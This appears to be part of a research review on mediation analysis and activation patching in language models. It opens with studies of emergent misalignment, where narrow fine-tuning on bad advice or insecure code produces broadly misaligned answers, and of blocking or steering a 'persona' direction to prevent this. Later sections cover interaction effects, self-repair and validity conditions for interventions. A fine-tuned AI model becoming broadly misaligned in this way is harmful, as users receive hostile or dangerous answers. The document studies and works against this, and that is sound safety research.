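Nadaf also tried removing the persona component from the weight gradient, leaving the activations unchanged, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along the persona subspace. This run used LoRA on only two types of matrix. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a separate control that used the full gradient, and the model kept the narrow behaviour. Training with only the persona component of the gradient gave 11.5% misalignment and roughly 51% narrow behaviour.

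The feature may still be important despite this result. As with splitting a weight update by direction, controlling what the update writes doesn't keep the feature fixed, because later blocks can convert other changes into activity along the persona subspace. Another of Nadaf's experiments fits this explanation. Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream in a misaligned model, then extracted the persona directions again and found about 97% of them inside the removed subspace.

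### The lost narrow behaviour and the missing control

Before the experiment, Nadaf required the rate of the narrow behaviour, giving bad financial advice, to stay within 5 percentage points of its usual level, but it fell by 90 points. If the blocked model never learned to give bad financial advice, the absence of bad advice elsewhere isn't surprising, and the result can't explain how the effects of narrow training spread.

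This is harder to interpret because a judge's alignment score determined both outcomes, with a cut-off of 30 for broad misalignment and 50 for narrow behaviour. Anything that makes all answers much more aligned will therefore reduce both to zero. A harmless fine-tune retained 100% of its task under the same projection, but for the same reason this isn't evidence of a selective effect. Nadaf had a separate test of whether a model can still portray a bad character on request, but did not run it on the blocked model, so the projection may have removed either a route to misalignment or the ability to represent such characters at all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's one-pass results are more informative on this point, because misalignment fell sharply while the narrow behaviour mostly survived.

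The random control has the same weakness as in exchange experiments, because projecting out four random dimensions of 5,120 barely changes the activation, whereas projecting out the persona subspace removes a much larger share of it. Nadaf acknowledges that there is no control that removes an equal share. All the random runs also used the same random subspace, so differences between them reflect variation in training and can't be used to estimate how much the results depend on which random subspace is chosen.

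### Drake and Eberstadt's tests before and after training

Drake and Eberstadt studied a persona direction in other Qwen2.5 models, using four kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Model and training | Misaligned answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to another model | 32B, shares only its pretraining with the source | 2.83% | About 1.1% |
| Project it out after training | 32B, all weights, bad medical advice | 21.4% → 9.8% | About 22% |
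| Project it out during training | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% → 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Steer away from it during training | 7B, all weights, bad medical advice | 24.2% → 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

The first result, called a transplant, shows that the direction can cause some misalignment in a model other than the one it came from. The effect is small, and the average covers only three training runs because a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

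Projecting the direction out of the finished medical model removed about half of its misalignment. Doing so at every layer reduced the misalignment rate further, to 3.1%, but made the answers less coherent. Projecting out a persona direction taken from insecure-code training did not have the same effect, so the relevant direction was at least partly specific to the training data.

The third experiment is the closest to Nadaf's. Its blocked model largely retained the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that blocking a direction can reduce broad misalignment without preventing the model from learning the narrow behaviour, though it comes from a single training run for each condition.

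The training method also affects whether the persona is involved, as Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA ranks indicated. In their main comparison on insecure code, the misalignment rate was 3.4% after LoRA and 0.3% after training all the weights. They suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Before training, adding the persona direction lowered the loss on insecure code (slope −0.52). After training all the weights, adding it had almost no effect (slope −0.004).

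This supports their account, but the slope for secure code was already −0.37, so most of the initial benefit wasn't specific to insecure code. Training all the weights also doesn't prevent misalignment in general, since it produced about 22% misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice.

### What the opposite signs imply

Projection during training reduced misalignment in both studies, whereas steering away from the persona doubled it. The increase occurred in all three training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the optimiser compensated for the subtraction of the direction on every forward pass by adjusting the weights to produce more of it, and that the excess remained when the subtraction stopped. This matches the third row of the earlier arithmetic. Training would also compensate for the subtraction of a random direction, but there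 is no particular reason to expect an excess of a random direction to cause misalignment.

If this explanation is right, the increase is evidence that training on bad medical advice favours the persona. That supports the first half of the indirect path, from training to the feature. The extra 25 points don't measure how much misalignment the persona carries in an ordinary run, because the subtraction produced a shift that ordinary training would not produce.

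The same reasoning applies to their conclusion that movement along the persona direction isn't enough to install the behaviour. They based this on finding no broad misalignment when they steered towards the persona while training on insecure code. But adding a direction during training is preventative steering, which should reduce how much of that direction the weights learn to produce, so the result is weak evidence that the direction is insufficient.

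They conclude that removing the persona works when it is a shortcut for a covert task such as insecure code, but can backfire with openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. Nadaf instead attributes the opposite effects to the difference between projection and subtraction, noting that projection also reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model. However, that projection was applied to a 32B model after training, while the subtraction was applied to a 7B model during training. Neither study compared the two operations during the same training. Nadaf's projection did work during training on openly harmful financial advice, which is evidence against a rule based only on the type of data.

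### Whether the feature is "necessary"

Both studies call the persona necessary, but in different senses. Nadaf means that it was needed for misalignment to form, because the training recipe produced none with the subspace projected out. That claim should be limited to the model, recipe and length of training tested, since misalignment developed by another route in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model when training continued. The narrow behaviour was also lost, so it is uncertain what the projection prevented. "Projecting out the subspace prevented misalignment" describes the result accurately without implying that no other route exists.

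Nadaf limits the claim of necessity to training, because 64% of the misalignment remained after projection, so the feature is not strictly necessary for expression. Drake and Eberstadt use the heading "causally necessary" for the finished medical model, where nearly half of the misalignment remained at the setting that kept answers coherent. They later describe this as partial evidence of necessity. "Contributes" would be a better word, since a behaviour that survives the removal of a feature does not strictly depend on it.

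## Interaction between the feature and the rest of the model

Patching a feature into the base model and patching it into the fine-tuned model can have different indirect effects. This interaction can have two sources. The later layers may respond differently to the feature when other activations change, even if their own weights stay the same. Training may also change those layers' weights, and so how they use the feature.

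### Curvature in the later layers

The first source also affects patching between two prompts, where the weights never change. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues study this case in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. All four runs then use the same later layers, so a single function Ψ turns the residual stream into the outcome. If the change of prompt moves the mediator's contribution to the stream by δ_M and everything else by δ_B, then

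interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, which here means how much the effect of one change depends on the other.

Suppose a later unit outputs only the part of its input above 3, and the mediator and the rest of the model each add 2 to that input. Either addition alone produces an output of 0 and both together produce 1, so the interaction is +1. If the unit instead outputs its input capped at 3, either addition alone produces 2 and both together produce 3, so the interaction is −1.

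The interaction is zero if the change of prompt doesn't affect the mediator, or if it changes only the mediator. It is also zero if Ψ is affine between the runs, meaning that the outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations. Otherwise its size is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the largest curvature in the region, so small changes can produce only a small interaction.

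Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both indirect effects for every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that both effects put the heads in the same order:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to a singular or plural subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
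| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| The same | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts are nearly the same, which is consistent with the bound. But similarity can't fully explain the agreement, because the gender-bias prompts also differ by only one word.

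Researchers test interpretability methods on transformers compiled from short programs, where interaction is much rarer than in trained models. It was effectively zero in 99 of 129 such compiled models. A patching method that works well on them may therefore do worse on a trained model.

### One head with two very different effects

The name task shows how far apart the two effects can be. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The outcome is the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and the comparison prompt has new names with no repetition. Earlier researchers had worked out the roles of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in this task. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9:

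| Head | Role | Natural indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Giving L9H9 its original output while the rest of the model processes the comparison prompt raises the score difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Replacing its output while the rest of the model processes the original prompt lowers the difference by only 0.294, and the head ranks twelfth. L5H5 rises from nineteenth in the first test to second in the other. It contributes almost nothing by itself because its output is useful only to later heads that are also processing the original prompt. L9H6's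 contribution is positive in one test and negative in the other.

### Backups and self-repair

A negative interaction like L9H9's can arise when other components do the same job. Some of these are backups, which contribute little until the main component is missing. The resulting compensation is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the ablated head's contribution.

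Self-repair doesn't require a dedicated backup. Rushing and Nanda identify two other mechanisms. The first is the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the stream consists of one head's contribution, of length 3, and everything else, of length 4 and at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so normalising to length 1 shrinks the rest to 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, the rest is normalised to 1, which is 25% longer. The second mechanism involves small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when the head is missing.

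Testing components one at a time can miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads for the name task. The researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, little better than chance. They then removed the three main name-copying heads and ranked the rest by how much the effect of ablating each one had grown, which raised the figure to 94%.

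A negative interaction doesn't show which component is a backup for which. Four of the known backups resemble the main name-copying heads and have negative interactions, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them mattered about as much with the main heads as without them. L10H2 had an interaction of only −0.07, but its total indirect effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 without the main heads.

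Backups could also hide a feature's role after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model can produce the same harmful answers through a second feature, resetting the first to its base-model value will change little, even if the first feature can cause those answers in the base model.

### Interactions among several patched components

Patching two components together adds another term. If A and B are the losses from patching each one alone, then

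loss from patching both = A + B + cross-interaction.

Components that can replace each other tend to have a positive cross-interaction, because each matters more once the other is ablated. In the task of choosing a later year, ablating one MLP in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating only the next one lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Components that work in sequence tend to have a negative cross-interaction, because ablating a second one does little further damage.

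For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect contains a term for every combination of two or more components, which makes 1,013 such terms for a set of ten. In the name task, ablating the 26 heads with known roles lowered the score difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working, but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are ablated. A list that gives each feature a separate share of the effect therefore can't predict what removing several of them will do.

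Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, look for important sets without testing every combination. Their method, JuntaLearner, works as follows:

1. Give every attention head a trainable score that determines how likely it is to enter a set.
2. Draw several sets, patch all the heads in each one together and measure how much performance falls.
3. Raise the scores of heads that help to produce a large fall.
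4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, for example 20, 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 head in GPT-2 small.

The method can also hold some later components, called witnesses, at their original values so that they can't compensate. In the name task, patching the main heads as a group reduced performance by 0.14 and patching the backups reduced it by 0.74, which makes the backups look more important. Averaged over different choices of witnesses, the reductions were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. These averages are not total indirect effects, because they describe what the heads would contribute if some of the usual compensation could not happen.

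JuntaLearner's benefits over simpler methods are mixed. On a measure of how completely removing a small set of heads disables a task, JuntaLearner with one standard setting per model scored 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and task, while exact tests of one head at a time scored 0.64. Tuning raised JuntaLearner's score to 0.67, but the researchers picked the tuned settings by their scores on the same measure. Starting with large sets improved results in all three models, but holding every eligible witness fixed made them worse in GPT-2 and Llama. The clearest gain was speed in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where a run took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact testing.

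The cause in these experiments is still a change of prompt. The same search could compare a base model with its fine-tuned version by patching sets of base-model values into the fine-tuned model, but it would be subject to the second source of interaction.

### When the cause is training

The following derivation for changed weights is our own and does not come from the papers cited here. Suppose that, under weights w, the behaviour is an affine function of the feature's value m:

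Y(w, m) = a_w + g_w·m.

Here a_w is everything that reaches the behaviour by other routes, and g_w is how much the behaviour changes per unit of the feature. Training can change a, g and the feature's own value. This is the earlier linear model with c = g₀ and d = g₁ − g₀, so

interaction = (g₁ − g₀)·(M(1) − M(0)).

Each model is affine, so neither has any curvature. When only the prompt changes, both runs use the same g, so the interaction is zero. When the weights change, the interaction can be large if training alters both the feature's value and how later layers use it.

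For example, suppose that fine-tuning raises the feature from 2 units to 5, raises g from 1 percentage point per unit to 4, and raises a from 0 to 6 points. The rates of misaligned answers are then:

| | Feature at 2 units | Feature at 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 0 + 1 × 2 = 2% | 0 + 1 × 5 = 5% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 6 + 4 × 2 = 14% | 6 + 4 × 5 = 26% |

The total effect is 24 points. The natural indirect effect is 3 points (12.5% of the total effect), and the total indirect effect is 12 points (50%). The interaction is 3 × 3 = 9 points.

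VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives in full, also separates out the part of the direct effect that depends on the feature. With zero as the reference value, the 24 points divide as follows:

| Part | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at zero | a₁ − a₀ | 6 |
| Reference interaction | (g₁ − g₀)·M(0) | 6 |
| Mediated interaction | (g₁ − g₀)·(M(1) − M(0)) | 9 |
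| Natural indirect effect | g₀·(M(1) − M(0)) | 3 |

The reference interaction comes from later layers responding more strongly to the 2 units of the feature that were already there before fine-tuning. It would remain even if fine-tuning had not changed the feature, so it isn't mediation.

Two studies suggest that training can change how a model uses a representation, though neither measured the interaction itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained a model to detect when researchers had added a vector to its activations. Separate affine maps for the base and fine-tuned models predicted the vector's later effects about equally well, but the predicted changes pointed in different directions. In the fine-tuned model, adding the change predicted for that model triggered detection, but adding the change predicted for the base model did not. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in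 Language Models* (2026) compared directions that represent which tool a model will call. In the last layer used for steering, these directions matched the corresponding output token 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly in instruction-tuned models as in their base models.

In a real network, curvature and changed weights can both contribute. Two more runs can separate them. Take the stitched model with fine-tuned lower layers and base upper layers, and run it with the feature at its fine-tuned value and again at its base value. Call the difference E. Then

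interaction = (total indirect effect − E) + (E − natural indirect effect).

The first bracket measures the effect of the changed weights by comparing different upper layers on the same surrounding activations. The second measures curvature, since the upper layers stay the same and only the surrounding activations differ. In the affine example, E is 3 points and the second bracket is zero. If both effects are present, using the other stitched model can give a different split.

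### Why one share is not enough

These invented results all have the same total effect of 40 percentage points:

| Pattern | Base model | Base model, fine-tuned feature | Fine-tuned model, base feature | Fine-tuned model | Shares mediated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| Positive | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 12.5% and 75% | +25 |
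| Negative | 0% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 75% and 12.5% | −25 |

The first share uses the natural indirect effect and the second the total indirect effect. In the positive case, the feature does little without the rest of the training change, but the fine-tuned model depends on it. In the negative case, the feature produces most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it from the fine-tuned model has little effect. Reporting both shares shows whether removing the feature would achieve much, which their average would hide because it is 44% in both cases.

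Zhou found interactions of both signs between early and late layers, and similarly recommends reporting the effect of late layers when they run on each model's earlier activations. Loos and Eberle reported both directions for the cache.

Sometimes the two numbers are close. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how strongly a hint such as "I think the answer is B" pulls a model towards a wrong answer. The final reinforcement-learning stage strengthened this pull in two model families. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The interaction was therefore at most about 12% of the total effect, so "roughly two thirds" is a fair summary of how much those layers' attention patterns contribute for that kind of hint.

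Laubrock found both situations with the same task. Besides stitching models, he exchanged activations after layer 16 at the positions following a textbook summary, where the prompt asks whether a person or an AI wrote it. The outcome is d′, as before:

| Model | Base model | Base, fine-tuned activations | Fine-tuned, base activations | Fine-tuned model | Natural indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
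|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.43 | −0.42 | 0.41 | −0.04 | −0.85 | −0.45 | +0.40 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.61 | 0.04 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.54 | −0.05 |

Fine-tuning lowered d′, so the positive interaction in Apertus means that the altered activations reduced d′ less in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. This may be because the later layers had adapted to the altered activations. In OLMo 2, the two effects were almost equal.

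Exchanging the activations of the summary at the same layer had almost no effect in either model. Laubrock concludes that fine-tuning changed how the question positions take up information from the text. The exchange can't rule out a change in the text's representation at earlier layers, because the question positions have already read the text by layer 16.

### A finding or an error

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interaction as evidence about how components work together. Reporting only the natural indirect effect excludes interaction, so that a claim about a feature describes only the feature. In the name task, however, this would rank L5H5 and similar heads near zero although the model depends on them, while several name-copying heads would rank too low if only the total indirect effect were reported. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their position from epidemiology,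 where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that interaction can carry clinical and biological information, though analysts often treat it as a nuisance.

The argument is stronger when training is the cause, because part of the interaction is then a direct result of training, namely the change from g₀ to g₁. Subtracting it would remove part of what the analysis is meant to explain. The interaction can also matter in practice. In the affine example, a feature value of 5 units goes with 5% misaligned answers in the base model and 26% in the fine-tuned one, so a monitor calibrated on the base model would badly underestimate the risk even if it measured the feature perfectly.

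Some measured interactions are still errors. If patching damages both mixed models and lowers each one's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points, the calculated interaction will be 10 points too high. Changing the outcome scale can also reverse the interaction's sign, as switching to log-odds did in the earlier worked example. The interaction is harder to estimate than either indirect effect because it combines the sampling errors of all four cells. With 1,000 independent answers per cell and rates near 20%, its 95% margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 3.5 for an indirect effect, so an apparent interaction of a few points may well be noise.

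## Conditions for a valid intervention on a representation

Damage from a patch can distort the direct and indirect effects as well as the interaction. The four cells measure mediation only if the intervention changes the feature and nothing else, and the feature and behaviour are what the researcher takes them to be. Six conditions state these requirements precisely. Any of them can fail without an obvious sign in the results, so each needs a separate test.

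### The feature means the same in both models

Exchanging a feature's value assumes that one direction represents the same property before and after fine-tuning. Suppose hostility lies along (1, 0) in the base model, but fine-tuning rotates it to (0.8, 0.6). A fine-tuned model with 5 units of hostility then has the activation (4, 3). A researcher who uses the old direction resets the first coordinate to its base value of 1, which gives (1, 3). Along the new direction, this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6 units of hostility. The patch has removed 2.4 units instead of 4, so the researcher underestimates the total indirect effect and attributes the rest to the direct path.

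A sparse autoencoder trained on only one of the models can cause the same error. If it was trained on the base model, its dictionary may have no direction for a feature that fine-tuning created, and a feature that rotated will look weaker than it is. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers may need to repeat the search for features after substantial fine-tuning. A simple check is to compare the dictionary's reconstruction error on each model's activations for the same text. A much larger error for the fine-tuned model suggests the dictionary misses part of what changed.

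Training a separate dictionary on each model creates the problem of matching features between them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of equal size for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They counted a feature as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some direction in the other dictionary. By this measure 94% of features matched, and the other 6% did not, even though both dictionaries were trained on the same model. A feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary may therefore result from how the dictionary was trained rather than from fine-tuning.

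A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once, which removes the need for matching. It uses both models' activations on the same text to compute a single strength fₖ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates the activations as

h₀ ≈ Σ fₖ·dₖ⁰ and h₁ ≈ Σ fₖ·dₖ¹.

A crosscoder gives feature k the same strength fₖ in both models, so the strength can't serve as the mediator, which needs separate values M(0) and M(1). The mediator must be the feature's whole contribution, which is fₖ·dₖ⁰ in the base model and fₖ·dₖ¹ in the fine-tuned one. Replacing the base model's contribution with the fine-tuned model's adds fₖ(dₖ¹ − dₖ⁰) to the base model's activation. Pairing the two directions still assumes that later layers use them in the same way. Crosscoder training does not check this, because it rewards accurate,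 sparse reconstruction.

To test whether the direction has the same meaning in both models, researchers can find it separately in each model by the same procedure, measure the cosine between the two results, and check whether the same texts activate both. They can also steer each model by a small amount and compare the effects. The condition is violated if the effects differ in kind, such as hostility in one model and sarcasm in the other. Effects that differ only in size are acceptable, because the difference may be a real interaction between fine-tuning and the direction.

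### Setting the feature leaves other features unchanged

This condition applies at the layer and moment of the patch. Changes in later layers are part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Patching a direction leaves the activation unchanged only along directions at right angles to it, and the directions of other features may not be. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, raising the activation by 4 units along one raises it by 2 units along the other. Such overlaps are unavoidable when a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained has 98,304 directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

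Sparse autoencoders add the problem of reconstruction error. An activation h equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error e, which contains everything the dictionary fails to represent. There are two ways to change a feature with direction d from strength f to f′:

- Add (f′ − f)d to the original activation, which preserves e.
- Change the strength within the reconstruction and give the model only the result, which deletes e.

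Deleting the reconstruction error can affect the model more than changing the feature does. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, replacing a layer's activation with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 2% to 8.5% of the increase caused by setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation is so destructive that a few per cent of the damage could easily exceed the effect of one feature.

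Preserving the error avoids this damage, but the error may contain the feature that matters. Leask and colleagues' dictionary of 1,536 features includes one for the phrase "make sure", and their dictionary of 768 features has nothing similar. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's average squared error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary. If a missing feature carries the behaviour, patching any feature in the dictionary will leave the missing one unchanged, and its effect will count as direct.

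A study that uses an autoencoder should include a run that reconstructs the activation without changing any feature. For any kind of feature, researchers can apply probes or a dictionary to the edited activation to see what else the edit changed. They can also test abilities that the feature should not affect.

### The value is one that the model could reach

Suppose that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exchanging coordinates between natural activations can produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned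 with the coordinate axes.

They also tested three methods used on real models: adding an average difference, replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it produces a chosen behaviour. With each method, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

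Such a departure can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 8 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. It can also mislead, as a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed illustrates. The network separates class A from class B using four numbers:

| Class | Natural activations |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
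| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network then outputs A, as expected. But this output comes from a unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero on all four natural activations and 0.5 on the edited one. The edit therefore produces the expected answer through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. In an extended version of the network, the same edit can produce a third answer, C, in a context where the network would not otherwise output it.

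Grant and colleagues note that the switch to A disappears if the edited activation is moved to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. That point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two natural class-A activations, but the network's score for class A is zero there too, so it doesn't count as class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a risk with mean ablation.

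To keep patches closer to the natural region, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering DAS's accuracy. In synthetic tests, subspaces that produced more divergence worked less well on new classes. The researchers caution that less divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

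Pulling an edited activation back towards natural examples conflicts with the requirement to leave other features alone. If two features always rise together in natural text, changing only one moves the activation outside the natural region, but changing both breaks the requirement. The mixed models in mediation analysis are unnatural by design, since neither original model combines base weights with a fine-tuned feature value. Correcting the whole activation in this way would change the effect being measured.

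The condition should therefore apply mainly to the feature's own value. An exchange satisfies it because one of the models produces that value on the same prompt, whereas steering may use a far larger value. For the activation as a whole, researchers can report its distance from the nearest natural activations of either model, list any later neurons that become active only in patched runs, and repeat the test in varied contexts.

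### The patch opens no dormant pathway

A patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output equals the second. On some prompt, the activation is (0, 0) in the base model and (1, 0) in the fine-tuned one, so the output is 0 in both and training has had no effect on it. Yet patching the fine-tuned activation's component along the direction (1, 1) into the base model changes the activation to (0.5, 0.5) and the output to 0.5.

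A researcher now patches the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the fine-tuned model into the base model. The strength along v is 0 in the base model and 1/√2 in the fine-tuned one, so the edited activation is

(0, 0) + (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5).

The first coordinate differs between the models but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 in both models. The patch takes the difference in the first coordinate and writes half of it into the second. This raises the output to 0.5, although the natural change had no effect on it.

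Here v has a natural indirect effect of 0.5, but it does not carry an effect of training, because training had none. Patching the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0.5, −0.5) and an effect of −0.5, so the two effects cancel.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. They used DAS to train a direction that makes the model act as if two names had swapped places in the sentence. They then removed the part of the direction that is disconnected from later computation and patched only what remained. The table shows how far each patch reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong one, where 100% eliminates the lead and a negative figure means that it grew:

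| Location | Whole activation | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the trained direction has a large effect even though patching the whole activation does not help, and most of that effect depends on the disconnected part. Many such directions can exist because the layer's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. The direction in the residual stream passes the test. Makelov and colleagues argue that residual-stream patches are generally less prone to this problem.

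Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are simply facts about how networks distribute information over many neurons. Natural activations vary along disconnected directions too, so a genuine representation can include a disconnected part. They add three objections to the evidence:

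- The test can reject a correct answer. Makelov and colleagues' own toy network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number clearly carries the signal, but removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect.
- The trained direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything.
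- In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction need only produce one known answer.

The 20% figure depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Wu and colleagues patched it at its reduced length, but patching the subspace it spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, means rescaling it to length 1. With inputs of 1 and 5, the edited activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect under this version of the test, because the toy network has only one output and removing the disconnected part turns both directions into the same one. The toy network is therefore a poor guide to how the test performs in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

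The objection about factual recall is sound, and Wu and colleagues are right that having a disconnected part doesn't prove a direction false. But the low rate of changed answers doesn't remove the main problem, which is that a direction can't be credited with 46.7% of the natural change if intervening on it shifts the score by that much but intervening on the layer's whole activation does not.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general account in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, when the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the two-number example, the effects of the parts are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

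Searching for directions with large effects tends to find ones that exaggerate the true effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search (DAS) on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the entire input. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the trained direction had three times that effect. When they trained DAS to match the true effect instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. These experiments compared prompts, but a search for the direction that best transfers fine-tuned behaviour would have the same bias.

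The best test is to patch three things separately at the same location: the direction, the rest of the activation, and the whole activation. If patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, the excess is not part of what training changed. For MLP neurons, a useful second test is to remove the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. Researchers should run this test in both the base and fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning may have altered the output matrix so that it now uses a direction the base model ignored.

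### Different ways of producing the same value have the same effect

A person can lower their blood pressure by exercising or by becoming dehydrated. Even if both lead to the same reading, the risk of a heart attack probably differs, so "the effect of a blood pressure of 120" is not a single quantity.

A feature's strength is also one number that summarises a much larger state. A hostility feature may have a strength of 5 because the user has made a threat or because the assistant is playing a villain. If the model behaves differently in these two cases, setting hostility to 5 has no single effect, and Y(0, M(1)) depends on how the researcher produces that value. The problem is worse when a study describes a subspace by its overall strength. In a four-dimensional subspace, (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5) have the same length but may represent different things. An exchange copies all four coordinates,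 which avoids this ambiguity.

Researchers can test the condition by bringing the feature to the same strength in several ways and comparing the resulting behaviour. They could patch it directly, edit an earlier layer, or use a system prompt that evokes the property. Similar results would be good evidence that behaviour depends on the feature's strength rather than on how it was set. Different results are harder to interpret, because editing an earlier layer or using a new prompt also changes other features. Researchers don't need the condition if they split the training change into components with separable effects, because they then don't have to set the feature.

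### The measure captures the behaviour claimed

The dispute over the name task is partly about measurement. Wu and colleagues point out that if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the gap in scores halves but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer alone. Both points are correct. A change in scores supports the claim that a feature contributes to a behaviour, but the answers must also change to support the claim that it controls the behaviour.

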